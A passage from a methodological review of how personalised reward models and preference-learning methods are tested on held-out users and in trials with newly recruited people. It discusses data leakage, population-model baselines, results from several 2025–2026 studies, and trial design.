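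*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) considers a different goal, predicting how a panel would label a large collection of items. Spreading a fixed number of labels evenly over the items gave better predictions than concentrating them on a few at all 15 budgets tested, and the difference was significant in 14. Additional labels on the same item helped less and less. In one collection, the first reduced the prediction penalty by 0.58 and the second by 0.22. The paper limits this finding to its own datasets.

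A study of interactive preference learning should avoid giving every user the same few test items. Suppose that differences between items account for 0.0225 of the answer variance of 0.25 in the earlier example. If each of the 20 users sees 15 items that no one else sees, the standard error stays at 0.038. If all of them see the same 15 items, it rises to 0.054, and adding more users cannot bring it below 0.039.

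## Prediction tests on people left out of training

Barreto and colleagues tested their adaptive reward model on 500 simulated users whose data was not used to fit it. Researchers can run the same kind of test on real people without recruiting anyone if a dataset records who gave each answer. They set some people's answers aside, fit a model to everyone else's, and count how many of the set-aside answers it predicts correctly.

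### Splitting by person

Suppose a dataset contains 20 answers from each of 1,000 people. A test could work as follows:

1. Randomly assign 700 people to the fitting group and hold out the other 300.
2. Fit the shared part of the model to the fitting group's answers, then freeze it.
3. For each held-out user, use five answers to fit the personal part, which is usually a short list of weights.
4. Predict that user's other 15 answers and record the percentage correct.

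The average of the 300 percentages estimates accuracy for new people like those in the dataset. A population model has no personal part, so it needs no adaptation answers, but researchers should score it on the same 15 test answers. They should also choose settings such as the learning rate without using those answers, because picking the best of 30 settings inflates a score, as does picking the best of several runs.

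If a population model predicts held-out users' choices well, that is evidence that the model transfers to other users. Further improvement from fitting weights to each user is evidence that the method transfers. This evidence covers only choices between existing outputs, because nobody in these tests steers a system.

Accuracy on the fitting group can be a misleading guide to accuracy on other users, as it was in Barreto and colleagues' simulation. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on artificial users whose preferences were mixtures of ten existing reward models. In the most varied population, PReF predicted 94.4% of the fitting group's new choices, compared with 90.3% for a population model. On held-out users, PReF's accuracy fell to 81.1%, while the population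 model's was 90.5%.

### How answers leak across the split

Shuffling all the answers together and setting aside a fifth for testing is an easy mistake to make. Nearly everyone then has answers in both the training and test sets, so the test measures how well the model predicts further answers from the same people rather than answers from new people.

Leaks can also occur within one person's answers. Suppose someone scores four chatbot replies to the same message, ranking them A, B, C, D, which gives six pairs. If the adaptation answers include A over B and B over C, a model can infer A over C without knowing anything about the person's taste. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, therefore kept all the pairs from one turn of a conversation on the same side of the split. Keeping whole conversations together would be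 safer, because successive turns usually share a topic.

Information can also leak when many people judge the same outputs. A model can learn that people usually prefer a particular reply, which helps it predict how new people will judge that reply but not how they will judge new replies. In interactive training the outputs are always new, so a strict test holds out both people and prompts. Eldagla and colleagues held out prompts in an experiment on artificial users. They also had all the users judge the same replies. If each user had seen only replies tailored to them and untailored ones, a model could have scored well for everyone by recognising which replies were tailored to someone.

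Splitting by person does not prevent every leak. Like reward features, LoRe (Bose and colleagues, 2025) gives each user a set of weights on shared scoring functions. Eldagla and colleagues found that its released code stored preferred replies as ordinary text but rejected ones as lists, so the rejected replies reached the model with extra brackets and quotation marks. The model could therefore pick the preferred reply without using the content. When they fixed this, LoRe's accuracy on held-out answers fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model it started from. They report, citing private correspondence with LoRe's authors, that this bug explains the higher published accuracies. They also corrected another error, in which the code used part of an internal layer in place of the pretrained model's scoring layer.

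An accuracy of 98% was suspiciously high, because a model can predict 98% of people's choices only if they would repeat at least 96% of those choices when asked again. The people who compared chatbot answers twice, three days apart, repeated only 68% of their choices.

### The comparisons that a claim needs

Researchers can learn little about transfer from a single accuracy figure. They need to compare four models on the same held-out users: the unadapted model (a pretrained reward model used as it is), the population model, a model fitted to a different user, and each held-out user's own model.

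| Difference in accuracy | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Population model minus unadapted model | How much other people's answers help to predict a new person's choices |
| Own model minus population model | How much the person's own answers add |
| Own model minus a different user's model | Whether the personal part is specific to this person |

Papers often emphasise how much better the person's own model predicts than the unadapted one. That gain combines the top two rows, so it can be large even if the person's own answers added nothing.

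A large difference from another user's model can be just as misleading. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read three of a user's past choices, write down what the user seems to want, and score new replies accordingly. On PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, it predicted 65.3% of choices from the person's own history and 57.7% from the histories of eight similar users. A population model scored 63.3%, so knowing the person's history added about two points. Most of the gap of almost eight points arose because other people's histories made the model's predictions worse, not because it had learned a lot about each person.

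The population model also matters in tests designed to be personal. In *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote pairs of answers to users' questions, one following the user's own criteria and the other deliberately avoiding them. The best of the reward models tested picked the right answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject, without any information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal criteria and what most people like. Their human raters also found the answers that followed the user's criteria more helpful, giving them 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5, compared with 4.3 to 4.6 for the others. A personalised model could therefore score 75% on this test without using any information about the individual. The test also has only one question per user, so it can't measure adaptation from earlier answers.

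The population model should differ from the personal model only in lacking personal terms. If the two also use different networks or training procedures, either difference could produce the personal model's gain in prediction. The cleanest comparison is between a fitted model and the same model with its personal terms set to zero.

Personal terms could improve predictions more for some groups of people than for others. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the room for personalisation as the gap between a population model's accuracy and the limit set by people's own consistency. It examines the five people who made the most comparisons in a dataset of Reddit summaries. The majority vote of these five matched each person's choices 81% to 87% of the time, partly because that person's own vote counted towards the majority. Even a perfect personal model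 could therefore improve on the majority vote by only 13 to 19 percentage points, and inconsistency in people's choices would reduce that further. In a set of artificial users, the majority vote matched some users only 33% of the time, which left far more room for personalisation.

If the personal model does no better than the population model, people's tastes may differ too little to matter, or the method may be unable to detect the differences from so few answers. Researchers can use *planted preferences* to help distinguish these explanations. They alter the data so that users have known, conflicting preferences, keep the number of answers per user the same, and run the method again. If the method misses the planted preferences, its failure to find differences in the real data is weak evidence that people's tastes are similar. If it finds them, the real data probably don't contain differences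 as large and simple as the planted ones.

### The InstructGPT contractors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 2022 paper that introduced InstructGPT, reports an early test on held-out people. About 40 contractors produced the training data, including rankings of language model outputs. The team divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the rankings from four groups, and tested the models on the fifth, repeating this for each group. The models correctly predicted 69.6% (± 0.9) of the held-out groups' choices, compared with 72.4% (± 0.4) for people in the training groups.

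Accuracy was therefore about three points lower on new people. It is harder to say whether 69.6% is close to the best possible, because that depends on how disagreement was spread across the comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If opinion split in the same proportion on every comparison, a model that always predicted the majority choice would be right about 84% of the time, but only 73% if some comparisons were unanimous and the rest were coin flips.

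This was good evidence that the reward model had learned more than the habits of particular contractors. But all five groups had passed a screening test that partly measured agreement with the researchers, so they probably resembled one another more than a random sample of users would. The test also didn't adapt the model to individuals, so it couldn't show how much a few answers from each new person might improve predictions.

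### PRISM and Community Alignment

Testing models that have person-specific parts requires datasets that record who made each judgment. One of the two in common use is PRISM, from 2024, which covers about 1,500 people in 75 countries. They talked to various chatbots, often about values or controversial subjects, and scored several possible replies from 1 to 100. To turn these scores into pairs, Lee and colleagues used only the highest- and lowest-scoring replies at each turn, while Zhang and colleagues used every pair except those with nearly equal scores. Lee and colleagues' pairs should be easier to predict, so accuracies from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

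PRISM has many people but few answers from each, averaging under six conversations per person. Community Alignment comes from a larger study of 15,000 people in five countries, some of whom answered far more questions. Eldagla and colleagues kept English-language answers from people with at least 50 usable pairs and sampled 200 of those people, who had a median of 225 pairs each. With this much data per person, personal terms are much more likely to improve predictions, but people who answer hundreds of questions may not be typical users.

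### Two methods that gained on held-out users

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, propose *meta reward modeling*, in which training rehearses the process of adapting to a new person. As in LoRe, each user's score is a weighted combination of shared functions, in this case two. Every user starts from the same weights w₀. For each person in the fitting group, the software uses a tenth of their answers to take one small step:

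w_user = w₀ − α × (gradient of the penalty on those answers),

where α sets the size of the step. It then checks the new weights on the person's other answers and adjusts both w₀ and the shared functions so that the step would have worked better. Users who remain hard to predict get more influence on these adjustments. For a held-out user, the software takes only the small step from w₀.

*Variational reward factorization*, the method of Lee and colleagues, instead measures the uncertainty in its estimate of each user's taste. A network turns every adaptation answer into an estimate of the person's taste, with a standard deviation. The software averages these estimates, weighting each by 1 divided by its variance, so more certain estimates count more. For example, an estimate of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 and an estimate of 4 with a standard deviation of 2 combine to 1.6. The software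 then compares the user with a small set of shared taste profiles, 12 for PRISM, and gives more weight to the scoring functions of the closest profiles. When those functions disagree about a pair of replies, the predicted preference moves closer to 50%. A score gap of 1 normally gives a prediction of 73%, but if the gap has a variance of 4 across the functions, the prediction drops to 65%.

Both papers randomly assigned half the users to the fitting group and held out the rest. Cai and colleagues used 20 random splits, and Lee and colleagues used five. The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out users. In the Reddit tests, 40 people compared summaries, and 20 of them were held out.

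| Test | Unadapted | Population | LoRe | New method | Gain over unadapted | Gain over population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, PRISM | 59.5 | 64.2 | 63.1 | 64.9 | 5.4 | 0.7 |
| Cai and colleagues, Reddit | 62.6 | 68.2 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| Lee and colleagues, PRISM | 54.9 | 60.2 | 59.7 | 61.6 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| Lee and colleagues, Reddit | 51.8 | 60.4 | 61.0 | 62.4 | 10.6 | 2.0 |

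Cai and colleagues report a headline accuracy of 65.2% on PRISM, but they obtained it with a newer pretrained model than most of the other methods use. The table gives results with the older model throughout, which makes the comparison fairer.

In every row, most of the gain over the unadapted model comes from the population model, which uses no information about the individual. The remaining gain is 0.7 to 2.0 points. Lee and colleagues' method gained 4.6 points over the population model on the artificial users with the most varied tastes, so its advantage was much smaller with real people.

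Even the remaining gain may not come from personalization. Neither paper reports the accuracy of its own fitted model with the personal part switched off. When Lee and colleagues replaced their new training penalty with the ordinary Bradley–Terry one, accuracy on held-out PRISM users fell by 3.5 points, to 58.1%. The choice of penalty can therefore change accuracy by more than the method's entire 1.4-point advantage over the population model. Their method's lead over its closest competitor was also largest when each user gave only one adaptation answer, which suggests that much of the lead came from a better shared part. Cai and colleagues, however, found that accuracy on held-out users rose steadily with the number of adaptation answers, which is better evidence that the personal answers helped.

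Cai and colleagues also found that accuracy was only 37.9% for the tenth of held-out PRISM users their method predicted worst. This doesn't by itself show that these users have unusual tastes, because choosing the worst users after the test also selects people for whom the method did badly by chance. If the true accuracy were 65% for everybody and each person had ten test answers, the worst tenth would still average about 37%. To find people whom the model serves badly, researchers would have to identify them with one set of answers and measure their accuracy on another.

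### Personal terms that added nothing

Eldagla and colleagues built the comparison with a population model into their method, *reward basis decomposition*. They used a pretrained reward model to turn each reply y into an embedding e(y), a list of 4,096 numbers, and never changed that model. User u's score for the reply is

r_u(y) = e(y) · (s + d_u),

where s is a list of weights shared by everyone, d_u is the user's personal deviation, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Training fits s and all the deviations together, with penalties that keep both small. The deviations can vary only along a few shared dimensions, from 1 to 20 in the experiments. Setting every d_u to zero leaves a population model that is otherwise identical.

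The first test used new answers from the same 200 Community Alignment users who supplied the training answers. The pretrained model predicted 64.0% of choices correctly. The new method was 3.0 points more accurate (± 0.4), while LoRe was 3.2 points less accurate (± 0.5). LoRe predicted only 61% of the new answers after fitting 99.5% of the training answers, so it had largely memorised them.

The personal terms contributed nothing to the three-point gain. Accuracy with them was 0.07 points lower than without them, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Removing the penalty on the deviations made no measurable difference, so the penalty probably wasn't keeping them too small to matter. The personal terms also didn't help the 37 users with at least 250 pairs each.

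To test the model on new people, the researchers fitted the shared part to 140 users and held out 60. The population model scored 66.6% on the held-out users, compared with 63.8% for the unadapted model. This 2.9-point gain was almost the same as the gain for familiar users. They then fitted a personal deviation to each held-out user's adaptation answers. The table gives the average over three seeds, in percentage points, and the last column gives the usual t-interval for three runs.

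| Adaptation answers | Accuracy after adaptation | Change from population model (standard deviation) | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.4 | −1.2 (1.3) | −4.4 to +2.0 |
| 10 | 65.5 | −1.1 (1.0) | −3.5 to +1.3 |
| 25 | 66.3 | −0.3 (0.4) | −1.2 to +0.6 |
| 50 | 66.1 | −0.5 (0.3) | −1.4 to +0.3 |

Eldagla and colleagues conclude that adaptation made predictions worse when users gave few answers, because the personal terms fitted noise. This is plausible, since the population model misses a third of people's choices and five answers are a poor guide to the choices it misses. But at five answers, the spread between seeds is as large as the decline in prediction quality, and all four intervals include zero. The evidence that adaptation didn't help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it hurt. The intervals also cover only the variation between seeds, so they may leave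 out the uncertainty from testing only 60 people.

### What the planted preferences rule out

To check that their method could find personal preferences, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users who liked some qualities in a text and disliked others. In one run, a shared model predicted 52% of these users' choices, while the users' own models predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own model predicted that user's choices 40 points better than another user's model did. The difference was about zero for the real people in both datasets.

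They also planted preferences in PRISM itself, using 15 pairs per user. They divided the users into two groups with opposite preferences and altered the embeddings to match. With the weaker of two planted preferences, the personal models reached 88%, while a shared model stayed at 57%. PRISM's few answers per person were therefore enough for the method to find a preference of this kind.

The planted preferences were very strong, however. Even the weaker one shifted the difference between two replies' embeddings by half its typical length in a single direction. If that difference were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, its typical size in any one direction would be about 1/64 of its length, so the planted shift would be about 32 times as large. Real embeddings are not spread so evenly, but a subtle liking for shorter answers could easily be much weaker than the planted preferences.

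The planted disagreements were also simple. In PRISM, one group wanted exactly the opposite of the other. Among the artificial users, a version of the method with a single shared dimension, which each user could only follow or reverse, predicted 89% of choices, so most of the planted disagreement must have been along one dimension. LoRe scored only 51% with one dimension because it doesn't allow negative weights, so it ranked the replies the same way for everyone. With two dimensions, it could include a direction and its opposite, and it also reached 89%.

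These checks rule out strong differences between people that a weighted sum of the embeddings can express. People could still differ in weaker ways, or in ways that depend on the situation, such as wanting short answers about recipes but long ones about politics. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that weaker or differently encoded preferences could exist. All their results depend on a single pretrained reward model.

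### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent conflict among the three papers disappears when they use the same comparison. In PRISM and Community Alignment, population models beat unadapted ones on held-out users by 2.9 to 5.3 points, and they were about as accurate for new people as for the people they were fitted to. Eldagla and colleagues confirmed the similar accuracy by splitting 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitting a population model to each. The model from one half predicted 67.0% of the other half's choices, compared with 67.2% for that half's own model. The papers disagree only about whether personal terms add another point or two.

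Differences in the data could explain some of the disagreement between these results. The papers that found gains used PRISM and the Reddit summaries, whereas the only test of reward basis decomposition on held-out people used Community Alignment. Its PRISM results come from users in the fitting group and show a difference of about zero between a user's own model and another user's. That is hard to reconcile with large personal effects in PRISM, but there could still be a gain of a few tenths of a point.

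The number of answers per person may matter too. LoRe scored below the population model on PRISM, where people gave few answers, but beat it by 0.6 points in both Reddit tests, where each held-out user gave 50. Yet 50 answers didn't help in Community Alignment, so the number of answers alone can't explain the results. The Reddit tests also held out only 20 people at a time, and the repeated splits regrouped the same 40 people.

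Linear models on frozen embeddings may be too rigid to capture personal taste. Lee and colleagues retrained their whole network and found a larger gain on PRISM than Cai and colleagues did. But Cai and colleagues still reported a gain using frozen embeddings from the same family of reward models as Eldagla and colleagues. Their method makes one small update from a starting point chosen for that purpose, which may make it less sensitive to noise in a handful of answers.

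A difference of one point is also hard to measure. Suppose the personal and population models make different predictions for 10% of answers, and each held-out user provides nine test answers, about as many as in Lee and colleagues' version of PRISM. Detecting a gain of 1.4 points with 80% probability would take about 440 held-out users. Detecting a gain of 0.7 points would take about 1,800, more than PRISM contains. If the benefit varies from person to person, the test would need even more users. The most useful next experiment would run all three methods on the same split of the same people, once with each method's personal terms and once without them.

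Such a gain would mean one more correct prediction in every hundred comparisons. Cai and colleagues note that prediction accuracy doesn't directly measure the quality of a system's responses. Lee and colleagues also used their reward models to choose between replies, but a language model with a description of each user judged the results. Finding out whether people would notice the difference would require trials in which new people use the system.

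Held-out users from one dataset also resemble the people in the fitting group more than other people do. Eldagla and colleagues tested the population model fitted to PRISM on data from Community Alignment. It predicted 59.8% of choices, compared with 63.6% for the unadapted model and 70.5% for a population model fitted to Community Alignment. Training on PRISM had improved predictions for new PRISM participants but worsened them for Community Alignment participants. The two studies differ in their questions and replies as well as their participants, so the drop can't be attributed to people's tastes alone. A company that fits a reward model to paid participants and releases it to the public may face all these differences.

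## Trials with newly recruited people

A personal reward model that correctly predicts one more choice in a hundred could improve its user's experience a lot or not at all. Suppose a system generates 16 answers and shows only the one with the highest score. Errors in scoring the other 15 do no harm if the answer shown is good, but one consistent mistake could give a bad answer the highest score every time. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, cite earlier findings that reward models with similar accuracy on pairs can lead to different results in use.

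In a live trial, newly recruited people answer queries, their answers affect what the system shows them next, and at the end they say whether they prefer the result. Stored answers can't reproduce this process, because an early answer can lead the system to produce outputs that nobody has judged before, and only the person who gave that answer can say whether they like those outputs.

Four recent studies tested a method on new people, though not all were live trials in this full sense. Peng and colleagues personalised app screens for new users by comparing these users with 20 earlier ones. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) used a few queries to find the answer or image a person would like best. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on the preferences of invented users in *FSPO* and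 tried it on real ones. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić learned from one group which features of a robot's signals matter to people, then used those features to model another group's preferences.

| Study | New people | Whose preferences | Did answers change later questions? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennler and colleagues | 42 | Their own | Only in two rankings of earlier favourites | Prediction of the person's rankings |
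| Singh and colleagues | 50 | Their own | Apparently not | Choice between personalised and other answers |
| Pădurean and colleagues | 960 | Half their own, half role-played | Yes | Choice between the selected and a standard answer |
| Peng and colleagues | 12 | Their own | Yes | Choice among screens from four systems |

### New people without a live loop

Dennler and colleagues first asked 25 people to design signals for Kuri, a small robot that finds lost objects. Each signal combined a video, a sound and a head movement, and people could search through 5,192 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements. The researchers recorded which options people tried on the robot and which they ignored. People tried 73 options on average and spent about 9 seconds on each, compared with 27 seconds to answer an ordinary query.

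A network then learned to turn every option into a list of features. The method, CLEA, takes two options that a person tried, A and P, and one that the person ignored, N, and computes the penalty

max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0),

where d is the squared distance between two lists of features and α is a margin. The penalty disappears once N is further from A than P is, by at least α. Training also uses the reverse case, with two ignored options and one that the person tried. Options that attract the same people should therefore end up close together.

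The researchers froze these features and recruited 42 new people, who each ranked five options ten times for one kind of signal. They fitted a reward model to 70% of each person's data and used it to predict the rest. This tests whether the features transfer to new people when the personal part of the model comes from each person's own answers. Nobody received a signal chosen by their fitted model, so the outcome of using one is still a prediction.

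For videos and sounds, the most accurate predictions came from CLEA combined with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. For head movements, the paper's main text reports an advantage for this combination over some alternatives, but the corrected tests in the appendix found no significant differences between the seven sets of features, one of which came from an untrained network with random weights.

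Dennler and colleagues also measured how quickly a simple model closed in on each person's favourite. A version of CLEA came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, but which version did so varied. With eight features, the version that was best for sounds came second to last for head movements. A researcher planning a new trial would have to choose one version in advance and could easily pick the wrong one.

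### Ten queries about dinner

UserAlign, the method of Pădurean and colleagues, starts with a question, such as what to cook for dinner, and a fixed pool of 20 generated answers, or 40 for images. An existing network turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the person's score for the answer is a weighted sum of those numbers. After each choice between two answers, UserAlign discards every set of weights that would have led to the opposite choice. It then shows the answer that scores highest under the best-fitting weights, next to the answer that could beat it by the widest margin under any remaining weights.

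UserAlign assumes that people are perfectly consistent, which lets it learn quickly but makes it vulnerable to inconsistent answers. The people who compared chatbot answers twice, three days apart, behaved as if they picked their favourite about 80% of the time. At that rate, only 11% of people (0.8¹⁰) would get through ten queries without ruling out their true weights. If no weights remain, UserAlign falls back on the best-fitting ones.

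The simulated users in this study were language models that played a persona and answered with very little randomness, so the assumption fit them well. After about 11 queries on food, they preferred UserAlign's selection to the language model's standard answer every time. Real people who followed their own tastes preferred UserAlign's selection 86% of the time after ten queries.

The trial with real people had 960 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The software randomly assigned each person to food or images, to UserAlign or queries about random pairs, and to answering from their own preferences or as a persona they were given. Each of the eight combinations had 120 people, who each did one session of about seven and a half minutes. Participants did not know which method they were using.

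The table gives the percentage of participants who preferred the selected answer to the standard one after all 10 queries about food or all 20 about images. The standard errors of the differences are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Task and preferences | Random pairs | UserAlign | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, role-played | 78.3 | 89.2 | 10.9 (4.7) |
| Food, own | 76.7 | 85.8 | 9.1 (5.0) |
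| Images, role-played | 81.5 | 90.0 | 8.5 (4.5) |
| Images, own | 79.2 | 82.4 | 3.2 (5.1) |

Averaged over the two tasks, UserAlign's lead was 9.7 points among role-players (95% interval about 3 to 16) and 6.2 points among people who followed their own preferences (about −1 to 13). Pădurean and colleagues conclude that UserAlign consistently outperformed random pairs. The role-players' results support this, but they measure only how well the method recovers a goal that someone else assigned. The evidence is weaker for people who followed their own preferences, especially for images.

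Both ways of choosing pairs worked far better than no queries. With people's own preferences, a random answer from the pool beat the standard one only 42% to 44% of the time. This improvement is good evidence that the method transfers, because each new person supplied their own answers. It is unclear how much of the gain came from personalization, because the pool may contain a few dishes that nearly everyone prefers to the standard suggestion. The researchers could have tested this by showing each person an answer selected for someone else in their group who had the same question. With ten questions per task, about 12 people in each group probably answered each one.

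Familiarity may also have helped UserAlign. It keeps its current top answer on the screen and compares it with others, so by the end a person may have chosen the same answer several times and may choose it again out of habit. Random pairs show each answer only once on average.

### Help from earlier users

Peng and colleagues wanted new users to answer queries only once, before requesting any screens, so they drew on other people's judgments. Twenty people had judged the same 600 pairs of generated app screens, and two of them agreed on an average of 62% of the pairs. The method describes a new user as a mixture of these 20 people, who start with equal weights. After each answer, the software multiplies each person's weight by the probability that this person would have given the same answer, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

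Suppose there were only two earlier users, one with an 80% chance of choosing screen A and the other with a 30% chance. If the new user chooses A, the weights move from 50% each to 73% and 27%. The software picks the next query to reduce its uncertainty about the weights as much as possible. To judge a new pair of screens, it finds similar pairs among the 600 and takes a weighted vote of the earlier users' choices.

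The 12 participants in the trial described their tastes in writing and answered eight queries. They then compared unlabeled screens from four systems for 20 new requests.

| How the system produced the screen | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| No information about the user | 41.3% |
| Generated from the user's written description | 47.5% |
| Same, with a language model picking the best of 16 by the description | 50.9% |
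| Same, with the mixture of earlier users picking the best of the same 16 | 60.4% |

The researchers repeatedly resampled the participants, and the mixture came first in 96.8% of the resamples. They were right to resample people instead of comparisons, because all the answers came from 12 people. The mixture's lead over the language model's picks is less certain across requests. It did better on 12 of the 20 requests, and if the two were equally good, it would do at least that well a quarter of the time.

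The trial also can't separate the effect of the participants' own answers from that of the earlier users' taste. In a test on stored answers, a pretrained model for judging screens predicted 56.5% of a new person's choices. The mixture predicted 61.1% with equal weights and 62.1% after eight answers from that person. Most of the improvement therefore came from the 20 earlier users and required no answers from the new person. The participants never compared screens picked with their own weights against screens picked with equal weights, so much of the live result may also come from the earlier users' taste.

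The same problem affects the trial by Singh and colleagues. They used language models to invent 1,500 people of various ages, genders and places of residence and to choose between answers on their behalf. (One sentence in the paper mistakenly calls them real users.) They then trained a small language model to use a few of a person's choices to write answers suited to that person. Fifty people recruited through the research platform Prolific chose between some pairs of answers and judged the resulting personalised answers to 11 questions. They preferred these to the original model's answers 68.2% of the time, and to those of a model trained to imitate answers from the same data 72.3% of the time.

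Singh and colleagues report a p-value of about six in a billion, but their test treats answers from the same person as independent. The result would probably survive a correction for this pseudoreplication. If all 50 people took part in the comparison and each had always chosen the same way, 34 would have favoured the personalised answers, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.008.

It is less clear that personalisation produced the result. With the invented users, a model given ordinary preference training, apparently without any information about the user, beat the original model 72.4% of the time, more often than the personalised model did with real people. The trial shows that training on invented people can produce answers that real people prefer, but a general improvement in quality could explain the whole gain.

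### A blind comparison of three models

If one person has trained an AI assistant through their choices and is happy with the result, researchers can test whether this would hold for others. They would first freeze the software and write an analysis plan that includes the number of queries, the main comparison and the rules for excluding data. They would also state the population, such as adults in Germany who use a chatbot every week, and recruit from it as randomly as they can.

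Each participant then trains a model from the same starting point. Afterwards, participants compare outputs for new tasks from their own model, another participant's model and a population model, without knowing which model produced which output. Each participant's model should go to exactly one other person, so that a single unusually good or bad model can't decide the result. The population model should use the same network and training method but be fitted to answers from an earlier group, so that none of its training data comes from the people who judge it. Outputs from the untrained system serve as a baseline.

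These are the comparisons from the tests on stored answers, but now people judge the results of training that they steered themselves.

| What participants prefer | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Own model over both others | The method learns something about each person that other people's answers don't provide. The method transfers better than the trained models do. |
| Own model over another participant's, but not over the population model | Training captures personal taste, but pooled answers serve people at least as well. |
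| Population model over both others, which tie | There is no sign of personal taste, and one person gives too few answers to train a good model. |
| No difference between the three, but all beat the untrained system | People want much the same thing. Both the method and the trained models transfer. |
| No model over the untrained system | The original success was luck, or depended on something about the original trainer. |

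Comparing a participant's model with another participant's is the best test of whether training captured personal taste, because both models were trained by the same procedure on the same number of answers. The population model could win simply because it was trained on more data.

Researchers need to define a tie in advance, for example as a 95% interval entirely between 45% and 55%. A small trial that finds no significant difference has not shown that people like the models equally.

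To test whether the original trainer's model would suit other people, a trial should also have participants judge that model, as 20 judges did for a single jumping robot in ICPL. Because each participant also trains a model, the trial would show whether the original trainer's model is unusual.

### Order, dropouts and repeat runs

Each model should appear equally often on each side of the screen and equally often early and late in the session, because people may favour one side or lose patience. The software can shuffle all the comparisons together.

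Hiding the labels may not be enough to make the comparison blind, because a person who has watched a robot for an hour may recognise its walk and favour it out of pride. Researchers can wait a few days before the comparison and then ask participants to guess which outputs came from their own model. If most guesses are right even when people preferred another model's output, the trial was not blind.

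Some people will quit before they finish training. Suppose 100 people start, 80 finish, and 48 of those prefer their own model to the population model. That is 60% of finishers. If none of the 20 who left would have preferred their own model, the figure for everyone who started is 48%, and if all of them would have, it is 68%. The lower figure may be nearer the truth, since people probably leave because training is going badly. If the claim is about the method, the analysis plan should count a person who can't bear to finish as a failure. Researchers can still invite people who leave to compare the population model with the untrained system, since that comparison doesn't require them to train anything.

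After they finish judging, a random quarter of the participants could train a second model with a new seed. Waiting until then keeps the extra practice from affecting the main results. If someone prefers a stranger's model to their own, the method may suit them badly, or they may have had one unlucky run. If they also prefer the stranger's model to their second one, bad luck is a less likely explanation.

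### People made worse off

An average can hide people for whom personal training makes things worse. Suppose 100 people each make 20 comparisons, and overall they prefer their own model to the population model 56% of the time. Everyone's true rate might be 56%, or 60 people might prefer their own model 70% of the time and the other 40 only 35% of the time, which gives the same average. In the second case, a company that sees only the average might give everyone a personal model and leave 40% of its users with something they like less.

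The number of people whose own model won fewer than ten comparisons does not directly measure how many were made worse off. If everyone's true win rate were 56%, nobody would be worse off, but about 22 of the 100 would still fall below ten by chance. In the divided population, where 40% are made worse off, about 36 would. The difference between 22 and 36 is still informative.

Prevalence inference can correct for false positives if each person makes enough comparisons. With 20 comparisons each, a test at the 5% level would identify only about a quarter of the people whose true rate is 35%, but with 100 it would identify about 90% of them. Participants should also say how much better the preferred output is, since a slight loss for many people may matter less than a severe loss for a few.

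In the UserAlign trial, 14% of the people who chose food by their own taste preferred the standard answer to the selected one. Each person made that comparison only once, so some may have been undecided and others may have received a selected answer that suited them poorly.

### The same pools and short sessions

New participants often resemble the people who helped to develop the method. Dennler and colleagues recruited both groups from students at one university, by email, flyers and word of mouth. Peng and colleagues' 12 participants came from the researchers' institution, were aged 25 to 32 and had all studied or practised interface design. Singh and colleagues did better by balancing their Prolific participants by gender and continent, but everyone on Prolific has chosen to take part in paid online studies. The direct remedy is to repeat the trial with the same frozen software on people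 recruited in another way.

Most of these trials also measured first impressions. UserAlign's participants judged the result within minutes of answering the queries. Someone who likes a striking image at first may find it irritating by the tenth viewing, and an assistant that interrupts at well-chosen moments may still become tiresome within a week.

Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*. They used conversations with simulated people to train an assistant that offers help without being asked, then tested it with 34 real people over several sessions. Participants reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as the assistant adapted to them. Ratings can also rise because people get used to an assistant, so such a trial needs a comparison group whose assistant stays the same.

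Preferences may change after a trial ends. Peng and colleagues asked 13 of their 20 earlier users to reconsider the most contested pairs of screens, and these users kept 92.7% of their choices. However, they could see their earlier choices, which may have made them less likely to change them. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person may attend to layout at one moment and colour at another, and may therefore prefer different screens at different times. They also warn that a new version of the software that generates the screens could present users with different trade-offs, even if the users' tastes stay the same.

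A follow-up could measure these changes by having participants repeat some comparisons on the same day and again a month later, using the same frozen models. If they repeat 80% of their choices on the same day but only 65% after a month, the 15-point drop suggests that their preferences changed. Using a model may cause such a change, as people grow used to its style. To test this, researchers could randomly assign half the participants to use their own model for the month and the other half to use the population model. If each group comes to favour the model it has been using, part of the preference for a personal model is habit.
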